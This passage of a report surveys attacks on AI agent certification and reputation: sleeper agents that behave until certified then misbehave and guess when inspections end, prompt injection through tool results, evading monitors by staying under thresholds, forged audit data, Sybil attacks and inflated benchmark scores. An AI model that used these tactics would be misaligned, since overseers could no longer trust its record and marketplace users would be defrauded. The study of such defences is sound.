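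The strength of this guarantee depends on what Zhou's system hashes. For open-source tools, it hashes the source code, so any change to the code changes the hash. For closed-source tools, it hashes only the public description, such as the name, version and request format, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

The model is similarly hard to pin down when it runs on another company's servers, because the certificate records the provider's name for it. Zhou suggests running a sample of recorded requests again and comparing the answers. If n such checks find no discrepancy, the rate of discrepancies is at most

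1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With α at 5%, 100 clean checks would limit the rate to about 3%, and 300 would limit it to about 1%. But honest models don't always repeat their answers. Zhou compared nine models and found that they differed by a factor of 5.8 in how consistently they did so. The less consistent a model is, the more room the checks have to leave for innocent differences, and a cheat can hide in that room.

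Nguyen and Husain tested this kind of binding. Before an agent acts, their software compares the agent's model, standing instructions and a specified tool with the approved versions.

| Change to the agent | Attack stopped without the comparison | Attack stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered instructions | 27% | 100% |

The test that swapped in a different model is the most relevant to a manufacturer that wants to save money. The replacement, an older OpenAI model, worked normally, so the other agents had no reason to flag it. Only a comparison with the approved configuration revealed the swap.

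The comparison was fairly weak. It identified the search tool by its module and function names, so a poisoned tool with the same names might have passed. The software also relied on reports from the agent's own computer. Nguyen and Husain accept that an attacker who controls that computer could falsify these reports, and they suggest security hardware that would make this harder. The manufacturer controls the computer that runs its purchasing agent, so until such hardware is in place, an outside supplier's computing bills may be better evidence of which model the agent uses.

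Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that lets one organisation check a signed report of what another organisation's agent is running. The published results come from the simulation, which made the comparison within a single process, so they don't show how well the package would work between organisations.

Exact binding can also discourage security fixes, because fixing a hole changes the tool's hash and invalidates its credential. If approval takes weeks, the developer has a reason to leave the hole open, so a certifier that adopts exact binding needs a quick procedure for small changes.

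### Cryptographic audits and forged training data

Cryptographic audits let a company prove that its model is accurate without showing the model to anyone. The company first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one model without revealing that model. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the committed model answers at least 95% of the auditor's test cases correctly. Later, the company can attach a proof to each answer it gives a customer to show that the answer came from the same model. This prevents the company from swapping in a different model, even if nobody trusts its computers.

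In 2025, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* reported that a model can pass a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy and still get less than 30% right on new cases of the same kind. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) describe the attack more fully in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Their running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. The insurer knows the audit cases in advance and prepares its training data so that the model handles those cases correctly and denies nearly all other claims. It trains the model by the approved method, commits to it, passes the audit, and deploys that same model.

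None of the cryptography fails. The proof is valid, and the deployed model is the one that passed. The audit relied on the assumption that the insurer didn't know the test cases when it settled on its model. In symbols, the proof shows that

f(h, S_audit) = 1,

which means that model h passes the test f on the audit cases S_audit. The auditor actually wants to know whether h would probably pass on a new set of cases S drawn from the same population D:

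Pr[f(h, S) = 1] > p, for S drawn from D,

where p is the required probability. If the insurer chose h without knowing the audit cases, a pass is good evidence that the model would do well on new ones. If it built h around those cases, a pass says almost nothing about the rest of the population.

The failure is closer to maturity gaming than to a stolen key or a forged log, because the score is genuine. A back-check would therefore reveal the problem almost at once if it used new cases, but not if it reused the same ones.

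The attack worked on accuracy and fairness audits even when the attacker knew only a small fraction of the test cases. In the fairness version, the model treated two groups equally in the audit and decided entirely by group membership elsewhere. Luck and colleagues also prove that an auditor can't rely on a standard statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data, because the attacker can make the two look alike.

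Another version of the attack undermines certificates of differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record influences the model. The amount of noise is based on the influence of a single record, which assumes that each person has only one. A company can break that assumption by including the same person's record several times, without knowing any of the audit cases. The certificate then overstates that person's privacy.

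Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for cryptographic audits. Three were vulnerable to the attack, and three more would be if auditors used public test data, as the schemes' descriptions suggest. The other three resisted it. Two of these keep checking the model after deployment, when the cases come from real use and the company can't know them all in advance.

These are demonstrations against published designs, and no company is known to have cheated in this way. The main examples use decision trees, which are much simpler than the language models behind AI agents, although other types of model were vulnerable too. But auditors often make the attack possible by using public benchmarks, or by showing developers the test data before they must commit to a final model.

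The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases, which must be independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions also has the certified property in the wider population, apart from a small error that the auditor can calculate. A few hundred cases can be enough. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of scoring at least 95% on 300 fresh cases.

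New test cases are a continuing expense, because a test the company has seen can't safely be reused on the next model. For the purchasing agent, the certifier would need new simulated suppliers at every renewal that resemble the suppliers the agent will meet. The proof covers only new cases from the same population, so it offers no assurance about kinds of fraud that appear after the test.

The proof also holds only if the auditor follows the procedure. If the auditor accepts a bribe to send the company the cases a week early, the original attack becomes possible again, and the resulting certificate looks the same as an honest one. A public timestamp on the commitment would show that the company fixed its model before the official test began, but not that nobody had leaked the cases. Drawing the cases by a public random process after the commitment would prevent such a leak, as long as the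 pool is too large for the company to prepare for every case.

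## Models and simulations of gamed maturity scores

Fresh test cases stop a company from preparing a model for the exact questions, but the company can still concentrate on whatever earns points. If a marketplace raises an agent's spending limit once its score reaches 90, developers will look for the easiest way to reach 90, which may not be teaching the agent to judge suppliers better. Economists have modelled this problem for decades, and computer scientists have recently simulated it with AI agents. The defences in these simulations ranged from nearly perfect to completely ineffective.

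### How a reward changes what a score measures

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task leaves less for the others, so a bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. In one of the paper's examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores have a reason to drill what the test covers and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

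The purchasing agent's developer faces the same choice. Suppose it has 100 hours and would naturally spend half making routine orders reliable and half teaching the agent to recognise dishonest suppliers. If the agent's limit depends only on its count of clean orders, the second 50 hours do nothing to raise it, so the developer has a reason to move them to routine orders. The count then goes up without anyone forging a log or paying a bribe, while the agent gets worse at the work that the higher limit is for.

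Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer that can't measure an important task should often reduce the bonus for the tasks it can measure, and sometimes pay a fixed wage instead. A marketplace can't ignore scores entirely, because it needs some basis for deciding which agents may spend $10,000, but it can make less depend on any one score.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both their natural level of performance and their ability to game the score by pushing it above that level. When little depends on the score, it mostly reflects natural performance. As the stakes rise, it reflects gaming ability more and natural performance less.

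A simplified version of the model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose natural scores vary between agents with a standard deviation of 10 points, on a scale with no upper limit. Developers add points in proportion to what an extra point earns them, and their talent for this varies with a standard deviation of 1 point per unit of reward. If the stakes are s, the share β of the variation in scores that comes from natural performance satisfies

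β = 10² / (10² + s²β²).

The same β is the weight that a sensible marketplace gives to an extra point. At s = 1, natural performance accounts for 99% of the variation. If the stakes rise a hundredfold, as the order limit does, the share falls to 20%. If marketplaces took scores at face value, developers would gain the full reward from every added point, and the share would fall to 1% at the same stakes. The loss is smaller if the developers who are good at gaming also tend to build better agents, which is plausible for software.

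Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a score to more people can make it less useful to those who already rely on it, because each new audience increases the reward for a high score. An AI credential may therefore be quite informative when only one marketplace accepts it, but less so once ten more do. This can happen to a record of real orders as well as to public AI benchmarks, where inflated scores are the obvious place to look for the effect.

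### What 300 clean orders show

Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 300 orders in a row without an error. Zhou's formula for clean checks of a model, 1 − α^(1/n), also applies to clean orders, and gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the agent's failure rate. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 orders without an error. Dividing three by the number of clean orders approximates the bound, which is about 10% for 30 orders and 0.1% for 3,000.

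The bound applies only to orders like those in the record, so if all 300 were for boxes of screws, it covers only orders for screws. If the 300 orders went to only three suppliers, the sample size for predicting how the agent will do with a new supplier is three, and the same formula puts the upper bound on its chance of failing with that supplier at 63%.

The calculation also assumes that nobody picked the record from a larger set. An agent that fails on 2% of its orders has a 0.2% chance of completing 300 without an error. But if a manufacturer ran 300 copies of it, there would be a 50% chance that at least one would complete 300 orders without an error. The manufacturer could abandon each of the others at its first mistake, after about 50 orders on average, and submit the error-free copy with a genuine record. The certifier can prevent this only if it knows about every copy, or chooses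 the copy and the starting date itself.

None of this matters to a camouflage attacker, whose agent makes no errors because it hasn't started cheating yet. The marketplace has to ask whether the cheating would pay. If misuse brings in G, building the record costs C, and the expected penalty is E, a holder that cares only about money will cheat when

G > C + E.

Suppose each of the 300 orders costs $5 in fees and staff time beyond the value of the goods, so the record costs $1,500 to build. Suppose also that the expected penalty is $2,000, such as a 20% chance of losing $10,000. One misuse worth $10,000 then leaves an expected profit of $6,500.

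To remove that profit through a longer record alone, the marketplace would have to require about 1,600 clean orders, which would cost every manufacturer, honest or not, $8,000. Alternatively, it could raise the expected penalty to $8,500, which means a penalty of $42,500 at a 20% chance of detection. Staged limits would also work, because they restrict how much a newly promoted agent can steal.

The formula leaves out the honest business a holder loses by cheating. A manufacturer that expects to earn $50,000 through the marketplace next year won't risk it for $6,500. Camouflage suits holders with little to lose, such as a company about to close, a thief who has taken over an established account, or somebody who built the record only to exploit it. Their records can look exactly like those of other holders.

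### Waiting for the certificate

More evidence doesn't help if the attacker can wait until the examination ends before misbehaving. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for any test, including adaptive and randomized ones. The proof assumes that the attacker can behave exactly like an honest system beforehand, can see when the certifier issues the certificate, and keeps its access afterwards. It also assumes that later events can't cancel the certificate.

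Suppose the certificate allows H further tasks without inspection. The attacker can make a share v of them go wrong, compared with a share p for an honest system, and the certifier passes honest systems with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The attacker can then cause at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

extra failures on average. If the purchasing agent gets 100 uninspected orders, the attacker spoils half of them, an honest agent would fail on 1%, and honest agents pass 95% of the time, this comes to about 47 extra failures.

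The formula doesn't include the strictness of the test. If a certifier demands twice as much evidence, the attacker waits twice as long and then does the same damage. A strict test also requires many trials. In one of Singh's robot tasks, even an honest system failed 45% of the time. Reliably ruling out a failure rate one percentage point higher would take about 23,000 trials, and the study allowed for only 40.

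The experiments put language models in simulated settings. In one, robots planned a shared task, and an attacker could tamper with their collision warnings. The attacker did nothing until certification, which came after three clean episodes. The robots then received commands to move too close together in 34 of 36 episodes, compared with 6 of 36 in a similar run where the language model meant to direct the attack refused. The certification test was extremely weak, since Singh designed it to exclude only very high failure rates. A real certifier would require far more than three clean episodes, but according to the proof, that would only have delayed the attack.

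In a second experiment, Singh continued each of 48 certified banking agents twice from the same point, once with an attack and once without. The attacker planted instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned. The agents broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 tasks without it. The reference failure rate for this kind of agent came from 20 trials with no failures, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16.8% at the confidence level used.

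Hiding the date of certification may not stop an attacker that waits for it, because the attacker can use clues to estimate whether it has happened. Singh tested this with a language model that was instructed to attack but saw only a noisy clue before each task. The clue read "review" 80% of the time during the examination and 20% of the time afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that the examination was over rose from 7% during it to 74% afterwards. With clues that were pure coin flips, the estimate rose only from 14% to 49%. The informative clues raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per run, with eight tasks after certification in each run. This result is less certain than the others because some runs ended without a clear outcome, and if all of those went against the hypothesis, the difference could be due to chance.

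Continued monitoring with revocation helps. Singh's monitor compares the agent's record since certification with a range of higher failure rates, and permanently stops the agent once the evidence for a higher rate is strong enough. Although the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current reading, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 agents under attack and none of the 48 that weren't.

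Much of that reduction came from stopping work. The monitored agents completed only about 12 of their 24 tasks on average, so violations per completed task fell less sharply, from 50% to 31%. A monitor designed to detect only a single, higher failure rate allowed 4.71 violations. An attacker can exploit such a monitor by keeping its own failure rate below the level the monitor would detect.

The same method would give the purchasing agent's marketplace only partial protection. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1%, and the marketplace tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly stopping an honest agent over 100 orders. Singh's formula would stop an agent that cheated on its first order. But an agent that placed 50 clean orders first could place five fraudulent ones in a row before the monitor stopped it. Those five orders could be worth $50,000, and the manufacturer needs only one misuse to make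 a profit. Statistical monitoring limits how often an agent can cheat, so it is a weak defence where a single order can do serious damage.

### New identities and borrowed records

In whitewashing, a holder drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one attacker operates many false identities, usually to make them vouch for each other or outvote honest participants. Both attacks are cheap when anyone can register an agent for free.

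Marketplaces can discourage whitewashing by treating newcomers with suspicion, so that anyone who takes a new identity has to pay to build another record. For the purchasing agent, this costs $1,500, which is small compared with the $6,500 it makes each time. Higher entry costs would also keep out honest new companies, which look the same as whitewashers on their first day.

In some reputation systems, a cheat can shed a bad score by waiting instead of taking a new identity. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform on which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Every rating loses half its weight in three days, so that scores keep up with services that improve or decline. An unrated agent scores 0.5 out of 1. By Cairn's formulas, 20 of the worst possible ratings in quick succession would lower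 that score to about 0.1, but after 15 days without new ratings it would be back at 0.48.

Sybil attacks cannot be fully prevented in an open system. Xia and Wang (2026) report in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that earlier work proved no symmetric reputation rule can prevent them. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, regardless of who the participants are. An attacker can use false identities to build a copy of the honest network, and a symmetric rule must give the copy the same scores as the original. A certifier that confirms who controls each agent breaks the symmetry, but only if it checks properly.

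Xia and Wang mainly study how agents can gain trust for hard work from a record earned on easy work. When a marketplace has little evidence of how an agent performs at one skill, it also uses evidence from related skills. It estimates the agent's performance at that skill by averaging over all the agent's tasks, giving tasks from related skills a reduced weight β.

Suppose an agent has completed B easy tasks with an average score of o, and has never tried the hard skill. Its estimated score on the hard skill is

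βBo / βB = o.

When an agent's record contains only easy tasks, their weight and number cancel out of the average. A marketplace that counts easy tasks at a tenth of their value still arrives at the full easy-task score, because there are no other scores to average in. One perfect easy task gives the same estimate as 1,000. Reducing the weight or limiting how fast an agent can build a record therefore doesn't help.

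Xia and Wang tested this on published results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. They added an invented attacker with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no record on phone tasks. The system had sent every task to the best agent for it before the attacker was added, but it then sent phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them. Regret, which measures the ability lost by choosing the wrong agent, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attack worked equally well using a fresh identity with eight easy tasks, or several identities that split 24 tasks between them.

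Four defences were tested. Allowing borrowing only between statistically related skills failed because the two skills really were related among the honest agents. Capping borrowed evidence also failed. A detector identified the attacker perfectly, but that made no difference until somebody acted on the warning. The successful defence barred agents with no record in a skill from borrowing one, which cut the regret to 0.

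An attacker can get around that rule by attempting one hard task and failing. The failure counts in the average, and in the simulation the attacker needed 64 perfect easy tasks to outweigh it. With two failures, 64 weren't enough. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent rule is that orders for screws can't count towards a limit for machinery until the agent has bought some machinery. This rule would stop the manufacturer that split its orders into hundreds of tiny ones, but not one that bought machinery honestly for a few months before cheating.

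### Simulated sleepers and the F1 score

In *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT*, Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar (2025) found that attackers that behaved well at first defeated every defence tested. They simulated a network of 16 small devices with a shared ledger. Each device had a trust score, and a committee of the most trusted devices approved entries. Five devices were attackers, which behaved perfectly for 25 episodes and then began to lower the scores of honest devices. Three kinds of learning program defended the network, but after the attack began, their F1 scores for identifying the attackers were only 0.11 to 0.16.

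F1 combines two measures of a detector. Precision is the share of accused devices that are really attackers, and recall is the share of attackers that the detector accuses. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. If five of the 16 devices are attackers and a detector flags nine devices, only one of them an attacker, its precision is 11%, its recall is 20%, and its F1 is 0.14. Flagging all 16 devices would give a precision of 31%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.48. The learning programs therefore did much worse than flagging every device would have. That could happen because the attackers kept high scores while they lowered those of honest devices.

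The design made this result likely. The simulation counts a device as an attacker if its trust score is below 0.45, and it lets attackers subtract directly from other devices' scores. The learning programs can't correct a score because they can only make the committee about 10% larger or smaller, or leave it alone. The same programs achieved a perfect F1 of 1.00 against attackers that sent contradictory messages from the start. Padia and colleagues list a single random seed, so luck may have affected the exact numbers, and an illustration in the paper gives 0.22 to 0.32 for the same attack. Both ranges are bad, but the study mainly shows that attackers who control other participants' scores can ruin a scoring system.

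Chard and colleagues reported a much more favorable result on Cairn. Their camouflaged agents answered correctly for a while and then always answered wrongly. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the system caught an average of 95% of them within the simulated period, and it caught the rest in longer runs. Nobody in this experiment could change a score directly. Other agents used the camouflaged agents, saw that their answers were wrong and rated them truthfully, while their earlier good ratings faded.

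Detection on Cairn depended heavily on how the system assigned tasks. For agents that lied from the beginning, F1 was 1.00 when assignment was random and 0.94 when better-rated agents got more tasks. It fell to 0.07 when the system refused to use any agent below a fixed score, because the refused agents got no more work and nobody collected the evidence needed to identify them. An agent that gets no work can't do much harm, but a marketplace that relies on such a filter shouldn't treat a lack of bad ratings as a good sign.

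The ratings were reliable only while most raters were honest. Agents that gave all others the lowest rating did little damage in small numbers, but once they approached half of the population, the system classed nearly every honest agent as untrustworthy. An attacker with enough false identities could reach that share without persuading anyone.

DynaTrust also did well, for a different reason. In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the system on teams of AI agents that write code together, where some agents turn harmful when a trigger appears. A small language model reads every instruction sent between agents. If an instruction looks doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on it, and the votes of more trusted and more confident agents count for more. A harmful instruction lowers the sender's trust score much more than a harmless one raises it. If an agent's score falls below 0.3,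 the system replaces it with a fresh copy.

DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks across four kinds of team and five language models, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, and the teams completed 84.9% of their ordinary work, compared with 85.4% without any defence. A harsher policy that removed an agent after its first failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, but the teams completed only 66.5% of their work.

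Most of DynaTrust's success came from reading the instructions. When Li and colleagues switched off the part that updates trust over time, the system still blocked about 80% of attacks on average. Tracking each agent's history added roughly 12 percentage points, a useful gain but much smaller than the headline result suggests. Every agent started with the maximum trust score of 1.0, so sleeper agents had nothing to gain by building a reputation. The experiment therefore tested whether the system can stop a trusted agent that turns malicious, but not whether it can avoid trusting one too early.

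The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise. They came from a standard collection of harmful requests, whereas a fraudulent purchase may be an ordinary instruction to pay an unfamiliar supplier $9,800. Even against these attacks, DynaTrust was slow to remove a persistent attacker. In a test with 100 turns and 20 attacks, the agent's trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered, and the system removed the agent only at turn 69. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy works if the fault is in its memory, but if the fault is in the underlying model, the copy would have the same fault and a clean record. The defender would in effect have whitewashed the agent.

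*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026), a preprint from Robutler, an agent company with an interest in the subject, also reports a reassuring result. It describes a system in which agents gain reputation in a field when reputable agents use them for work in that field. In a simulated market of 50 agents, false identities, laundered reputations and rings of agents that promoted each other lowered the system's search precision from 78% by at most four percentage points.

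Precision here is the share of the top five search results that come from the right field, which is not what it means in F1. With ten searches, a drop of four points is two results out of 50. A dishonest finance agent that appears in a search for finance agents counts as a correct result. The two attackers ranked 39th and 42nd overall, near the bottom, which is better evidence for the system. But Seliuchenko's result doesn't contradict that of Xia and Wang, who measured whether the chosen agent could do the work.

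| Study | How the attacker comes to be trusted | What the system learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Normal behaviour until certification | Reliable checks, which end at certification | Unsafe commands in 34 of 36 later episodes |
| Xia and Wang | A perfect record in an easier skill | Checked results, partly from other skills | Regret rises from 0 to 0.94, or stays at 0 with the rule against borrowing |
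| Padia and colleagues | 25 episodes of good behaviour | Scores that attackers can lower | F1 of 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Chard and colleagues | Correct answers at first | Truthful ratings by other agents | 95% caught |
| Li and colleagues | Full trust from the start | The text of every instruction | 92.4% of attacks blocked |
| Seliuchenko | Links and calls between colluding agents | The pattern and subject of interactions | At most 4 points lower search precision |

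The defences succeeded where somebody kept checking the agent's current behaviour and the attacker couldn't corrupt the checks. They failed where checking had stopped, where the evidence came from different work, or where attackers controlled the scores. "Sleeper" also means different things in these studies. The sleeper in Xia and Wang's simulation won no phone tasks, because it was never good at them and its early failures counted against it. Padia and colleagues' sleepers, like competent fraudsters, worked perfectly until they attacked.

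### What simulated attackers leave out

A simulated attacker that beats a defence is fairly good evidence that a real one could, as long as the simulation didn't give it unrealistic powers. A defence that holds up in simulation is much weaker evidence of safety, because a real attacker may try something the researchers didn't include. So although Cairn and DynaTrust both did well in their own tests, their successes are less conclusive than the failures.

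The attackers in these studies also don't decide whether attacking is worthwhile. Padia and colleagues' devices are programmed to turn bad after episode 25. They don't spend money to build their records, risk prosecution or give up a profitable honest business. The results can therefore show how much damage an attack would do, but not how many holders would attempt one. A $10,000 limit might attract hardly any camouflage attackers, while a $1 million limit might attract professionals willing to behave well for a year.

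The researchers also choose the share of attackers, which changes F1 even when the detector stays the same. A detector that catches 92% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of honest agents has an F1 of 0.95 in a market of 1,000 agents where half are attackers. If only ten are attackers, it catches nine of them and wrongly flags about 20 honest agents, and its F1 falls to 0.47. Attackers made up almost a third of the devices in the study by Padia and colleagues. A real marketplace will probably have a much smaller share, so most of the agents a detector flags there may be innocent.

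Real attackers may also be more skilful than the simulated ones. Some of the language models that Singh instructed to attack detected that inspections had ended and increased their attacks, but they also miscounted and lost track of a certificate they had already earned. A person with money at stake could correct such mistakes or write a simple program that avoids them. Singh hasn't released the code or the detailed records with the preprint, so other researchers can't yet check how much these errors affected the results.

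In most of the simulations, a reliable check shows whether a task went well. Purchases are harder to judge, because a part may arrive late whether the agent chose badly or a ship was delayed, and a rival may leave a false complaint. Popularity cannot replace a reliable check. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found almost no correlation between an agent's ratings and its karma points on the site (r = 0.02). The model read only three comments per agent, but a marketplace that used karma as a maturity metric would apparently be choosing agents almost at random.

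None of the six studies uses records of real holders that earned a higher limit and then misused it. Marketplaces could collect such records without revealing business secrets. For each fraudulent agent, the records would need to include the date it got its higher limit, the number of clean orders before that date, and the date of its first fraud. If frauds cluster soon after the limit is raised, camouflage is a likely explanation. If they occur at a steady rate, ordinary failures and stolen accounts are more plausible, and requiring a longer qualifying record would do little to prevent them.

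## How published AI test scores have been inflated

There is no public data on how often holders game AI credentials, but outsiders have closely checked some of the scores that developers publish on AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. It resembles a certifier's trial, and a credential can include benchmark scores directly, as AgentDID's sample credential does with an AgentBench score.

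Benchmarks are an imperfect comparison for certification. Most have no pass mark, and the developer often runs the test and announces the result without a certifier. A high score brings publicity and customers rather than a higher spending limit. A benchmark also usually tests a model, while a certifier examines a particular agent with its tools and permissions. Researchers can study a public benchmark's tasks and grading, but a certifier may keep its trial confidential, which would make inflated scores harder to find.

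A score can be too high because the developer deliberately exploited the test, because the tasks or solutions accidentally got into the model's training data (contamination), or because the grading is faulty. Only deliberate exploitation is maturity gaming, but all three can mislead a relying party. Faulty grading can also make a score too low.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

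*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main one. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the result, but Arena doesn't deny that it allows private tests.

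Identical models can get different scores because different visitors vote on them. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error of about 21 points either way (a standard deviation of about 11 points), two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

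Suppose the model's true score is 1060. If a company submits N identical copies and publishes only the best result, it can expect a score of

1060 + 11 × m(N),

where m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of 27 copies would therefore score about 1082, although every copy is worth 1060. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of comparisons, but where four models fit into a gap of 17 points, it can move a model up several places.

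The same luck matters more when there is a pass mark. The purchasing agent with a true score of 85 had a 58% chance of passing with at least one of five certifiers. With 27 private trials, its chance of passing at least once would be 99%.

The versions a company submits normally differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer of 27 versions would score about 46 points above the average version. Roughly 35 of those points would come from picking a better version and 11 from luck.

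Arena bases much of its defence on this distinction. It argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, but those versions differed in quality, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. That is a fair criticism of the 50-point figure, but choosing among many results still gives developers an advantage.

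The better version may also be better only at winning votes on Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena requests. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Even so, if a developer had prepared for a test, a relying party would expect to see a large improvement on that test and hardly any elsewhere.

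Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, found this disappointing because a company can still submit dozens of versions and pick the one with the highest score. Arena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until it collects 2,000 votes after the release. These new votes are a good remedy because the company couldn't have used them to choose the model. But if Arena averages them with 2,000 earlier votes, the score keeps half of the boost from luck. A company that tests only ten versions also avoids the provisional mark, and in the example above the best of ten identical copies would still gain 17 points.

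Arena denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer can submit private versions and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Meta may therefore not have broken any rule. It acted like a bond issuer that seeks ratings from several agencies and publishes only the best, except that Meta could get all its scores from Arena. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

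### Leaked solutions and faulty tests

Selective publication inflates scores even when the questions and grading are perfect, but SWE-bench Verified had problems with both. The benchmark contains 500 real programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those that seemed unfair.

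OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the remaining problems, all of which an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests rejected correct fixes by requiring particular implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26 the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

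The share of faulty problems is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI audited the ones that were hard for its model. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best AI score at the time was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter whose name wasn't in the description. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the name from the release notes of a later version of the software.

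OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. The prompting model had the solutions and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

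Contamination raises scores more when a benchmark has faulty tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, 16 of which a model can solve only if it has seen the original fix. A model that has seen none of these fixes and solves 90% of the fair problems scores 76. A weaker model that solves 85% of the fair problems but has memorized half of the 16 fixes scores 79, so a buyer who chose the higher score would get the weaker model.

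Contamination can happen by accident, because the problems and their fixes are on public websites that developers use for training data. But a model deliberately trained on the solutions would memorize them in the same way. A certifier can reject the score without knowing which happened, though it would need evidence of intent before punishing the developer.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Lax tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers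 and 4.1% according to the automated review.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed some of them, equal to at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed what an unclear description meant, or remembered the original fix, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. OpenAI's experts had screened the earlier benchmark carefully and still made mistakes, so a small certifier writing tests for purchasing agents should expect to make some too.

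### The dispute over FrontierMath

Keeping the questions secret is one protection against contamination. The research institute Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult math problems collected from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark on the day OpenAI announced o3.

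A LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing about the funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post, calling the lack of openness a mistake and saying that the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.

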